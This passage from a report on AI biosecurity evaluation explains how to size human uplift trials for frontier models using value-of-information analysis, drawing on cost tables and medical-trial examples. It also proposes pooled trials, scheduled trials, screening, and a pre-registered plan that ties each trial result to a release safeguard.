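| 50 | $2.0 million | 1% | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |

Going from 25 to 50 experts per group costs another $1 million and cuts the chance of a miss by about 11 percentage points. The model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, so the extra experts avoid an expected loss of $0.2 million if a miss costs $10 million, or $2.2 million if it costs $100 million. They are therefore worth paying for only in the second case.

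The best sizes are 18 per group, which gives about 77% power, and 43 per group, which gives about 98%. The first is close to the 80% power that many medical trials use, so a developer who uses 80% out of habit is acting as if a miss would do fairly little harm.

Fixed costs don't change the best sample size, but they can make the trial a bad investment. If setup cost another $1 million and a miss cost $10 million, the best trial would have a total expected cost of $2.17 million, compared with $2.0 million for releasing the model without a trial. If a miss cost $100 million, the trial would still be far cheaper than releasing without one.

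Flight and colleagues recalculated the sizes of three British medical trials in this way. For a trial of computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, the best fixed size was 435 pairs of patients instead of the original 95. This would have raised the cost from £1.22 million to £2.82 million and the expected net benefit from £102 million to £107.3 million. For a trial of a drug for arthritis in the hand, the best size was 43% larger than the original and would have cost only about 10% more, but the net benefit barely changed. The best size for a trial of surgery for a broken upper arm was 10% smaller than the original.

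These examples suggest that planners should worry about a sample that is several times too small, but not about finding the exact optimum. Because the examples were retrospective, the analysts could use the trials' actual costs and results, so they knew much more than someone planning an uplift trial would.

### How much the guesses matter

Nobody knows with any precision what the prior should be or how much harm a missed uplift would cause. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that there is no objective way to find an "optimal" study size. Value-of-information analysis is consistent with this, because its answer still depends on judgments about both quantities, but it can show how much each judgment changes the answer.

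| Cost of a miss | Best number of experts per group | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 18 | 23% |
| $100 million | 43 | 2% |
| $1 billion | 65 | 0.2% |
| $10 billion | 85 | 0.02% |

The loss grows a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but the best sample size grows less than fivefold. The prior has a similarly modest effect. If a miss costs $100 million, raising the prior from 10% to 50% increases the best sample size from 36 to 52 per group.

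The best sample size depends far more on the minimum uplift of concern than on the cost of a miss. If a miss cost $100 million, lowering the minimum uplift from 0.8 to 0.5 standard deviations would raise the best size from 43 to 86 per group. Misjudging the cost of a miss by a factor of 100 would change the sample size by about as much. A value-of-information calculation can replace a conventional power level, but the developer still has to choose a minimum uplift of concern.

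*Pharmacist-led management of chronic pain in primary care* reports a similar pattern in medicine. Valuing a year of healthy life at £30,000 instead of £20,000 reduced the best trial size from 780 to 690 patients per group in one comparison and from 540 to 460 in another. This happened even though health was valued more highly, probably because the higher value made it clearer which treatment to choose.

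The table's very small chances of a miss are unrealistic because they account only for bad luck. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the task fails to capture how the model would help an attacker. Adding participants cannot reduce that chance. If a miss costs $10 billion, the task's weakness alone adds about $100 million to the expected loss. The developer should spend its next million dollars on a better task before recruiting more experts.

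A developer could also use the same calculation to disguise a small budget. If a miss costs $100 million and the developer can afford only ten experts per group, it could make ten look optimal by claiming a prior of 1.1%. Flight and colleagues say any prior needs a justification, and suggest using earlier research, expert judgement or pilot data. For an uplift trial, people outside the company should estimate the prior before they know the budget, and the plan should show the best sample size across their range of estimates.

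A company may also count only its own losses, such as fines and lost customers, and leave out the harm to the public. Righetti estimates the harm from the added deaths in his risk model at about $100 billion a year, far more than the losses in this example. The plan should specify whose losses it includes.

A shortage of virologists makes each participant more expensive, which raises *c* in the formula. It doesn't change *L*, because an epidemic could still kill as many people. The case for smaller trials in rare diseases is different, because fewer patients benefit from the answer, so it may be worth spending less to get it. *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* points out that most methods for designing trials ignore the size of the population, and that this can produce unsuitable designs when a disease is rare.

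### When the needed sample is out of reach

Developers could share the cost. Active Site's funders included the Frontier Model Forum and two charitable organisations, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. Righetti suggests AI companies could pool their contributions, or government AI safety institutes could run the trials.

Pooling also saves participants, because several models can share a control group. Four developers running separate trials with 50 experts per group would need 400 people, while one trial with four model groups and a shared control group would need 250. At $20,000 per participant, that saves $3 million. The drawback is that if the control group happens to be unusually strong or weak, it will distort all four results in the same direction. Active Site saved even more participants by letting people in its model group use any of three companies' models, so its main result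 can't show how much each company's models helped.

Shared trials need rules about what the funders control. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that funders were consulted on the design but had no authority over it. Two funders each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication. An industry-funded trial would be more credible if its contract guaranteed publication whatever the result, except for dangerous details.

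A second option is to run trials on a fixed schedule. Righetti writes in his post for METR that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. He proposes running trials about every six months, and more often over time. Each trial would test several models, and developers would use benchmarks to assess models released between trials. If continuous evidence became necessary, researchers could keep recruiting new participants and have them use new models as they came out.

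The proposal depends on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after a release. Righetti says it works if misuse is unlikely enough that some added risk is tolerable for a few months. It fails if the developer has published the model's weights, if the stakes are too high, or if the next trial is too far away.

Waiting for a result also has a cost. *Invasive urodynamic testing prior to surgical treatment for stress urinary incontinence*, which evaluates a bladder test, counts the delay to a medical recommendation as a cost of research alongside the trial's budget. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $100 million of harm spread evenly over two years. If the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 20%, six months without stronger safeguards has an expected cost of $5 million, nearly three times the price of the 86-expert trial. Under a fixed schedule, developers should therefore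 apply temporary safeguards to a model they are unsure about until the next result.

A third option is to use a cheap test to decide which models need a trial. Benchmarks once did this well, because a model that scored below experts probably wasn't dangerous. Righetti argues that benchmarks alone can't rule out the risk now that models beat experts on most of them. Screening with benchmarks would therefore still send nearly every model to a trial.

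Even a better screen would need to miss very few dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that a $50,000 test flags 95% of dangerous models and correctly clears 60% of harmless ones. The developer then runs the trial for about half its models, using the best sample size from before. If missing a dangerous model costs $10 million, screening lowers the total expected cost from $1.17 million to $0.95 million. If a miss costs $100 million, screening raises it from $2.1 million to $2.3 million, because the dangerous models the test misses cost more than the skipped trials save.

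The last option is to apply safeguards without running a trial. With the same 20% prior, and assuming a miss costs $10 million, this is cheaper than the best trial if needless safeguards would cost less than about $1.5 million. If a miss costs $100 million, the break-even point is about $2.8 million. Above these points, a trial is worth its cost because it will usually prevent needless restrictions on a harmless model.

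Righetti advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Recent filters for weapons-related questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to make them block fewer harmless questions. Once a company has a working filter, switching it on for another model costs much less, which weakens the case for an expensive trial.

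A small trial can still help if the developer requires less evidence before adding safeguards. Suppose missing a concerning uplift costs $100 million and needless safeguards cost $5 million. With ten experts per group and the usual 5% test, the total expected cost is about $9.5 million. If the developer instead added safeguards whenever the model group had the higher average score, it would restrict half of harmless models but miss a concerning uplift only 4% of the time. The total would fall to $3.1 million, less than the $4 million expected cost of adding safeguards without a trial.

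### A plan that ties results to actions

A trial plan should also state what the developer will do with each possible result. McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented company that tells the UK and US governments' AI institutes beforehand what would raise a model's risk level. The level rises if the model meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is a novice uplift of at least 30 percentage points. That threshold is much clearer than "meaningful uplift", but even a 60-point uplift wouldn't raise the risk level if the model met only one other condition. McCaslin and colleagues also don't say what happens if the trial is too small to show whether uplift reaches 30 points.

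A short plan for an uplift trial could start with these entries, filled in here for the illustrative case:

- Decision: whether to release the model with standard or stronger safeguards, who decides, and by what date.
- Comparison: the participants, the control group's tools, the task and the main outcome.
- Minimum uplift of concern: 0.8 standard deviations, with the reason and the names of the people who chose it.
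- Affordable sample: 25 experts per group. The minimum detectable uplift is 0.7 standard deviations with 80% power, so there is no gap to the level of concern.
- Analysis: a 90% confidence interval that includes everyone enrolled, with a rule for handling dropouts.
- Record: an outside organisation that holds a dated copy and publishes any later changes.

The rest of the plan gives an action for each possible result.

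| Result for the uplift (90% interval) | Example, in standard deviations | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Whole interval above 0.8 | 0.83 to 1.77 | Hold back general release until an outside team has tested the stronger safeguards |
| Interval above zero and includes 0.8 | 0.13 to 1.07 | Release only with stronger safeguards, and keep them unless a larger trial rules out 0.8 |
| Interval includes both zero and 0.8 | −0.07 to 0.87 | Apply stronger safeguards temporarily and run a larger trial within six months |
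| Whole interval below 0.8 | −0.27 to 0.67 | Release with standard safeguards, but require a 98% interval below 0.8 before publishing the weights |
| Trial invalid, for example because many controls used the model | None | Act as if there had been no trial, and apply stronger safeguards |

With 25 experts per group, a model that gave no uplift would qualify for standard safeguards about 88% of the time. A model with an uplift of exactly 0.8 would qualify 5% of the time, compared with 12% if the developer relaxed safeguards after any non-significant result. These figures use a normal approximation.

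The plan also has to allow for honest changes. After their trial ended, Active Site's researchers lowered the standard for success on one task because participants had received too little material to meet the original one. They made the change before learning who was in which group, and they disclosed it. A developer that changes its minimum uplift of concern should also do so before learning who was in which group, disclose the change, and publish the action that the original plan would have required.
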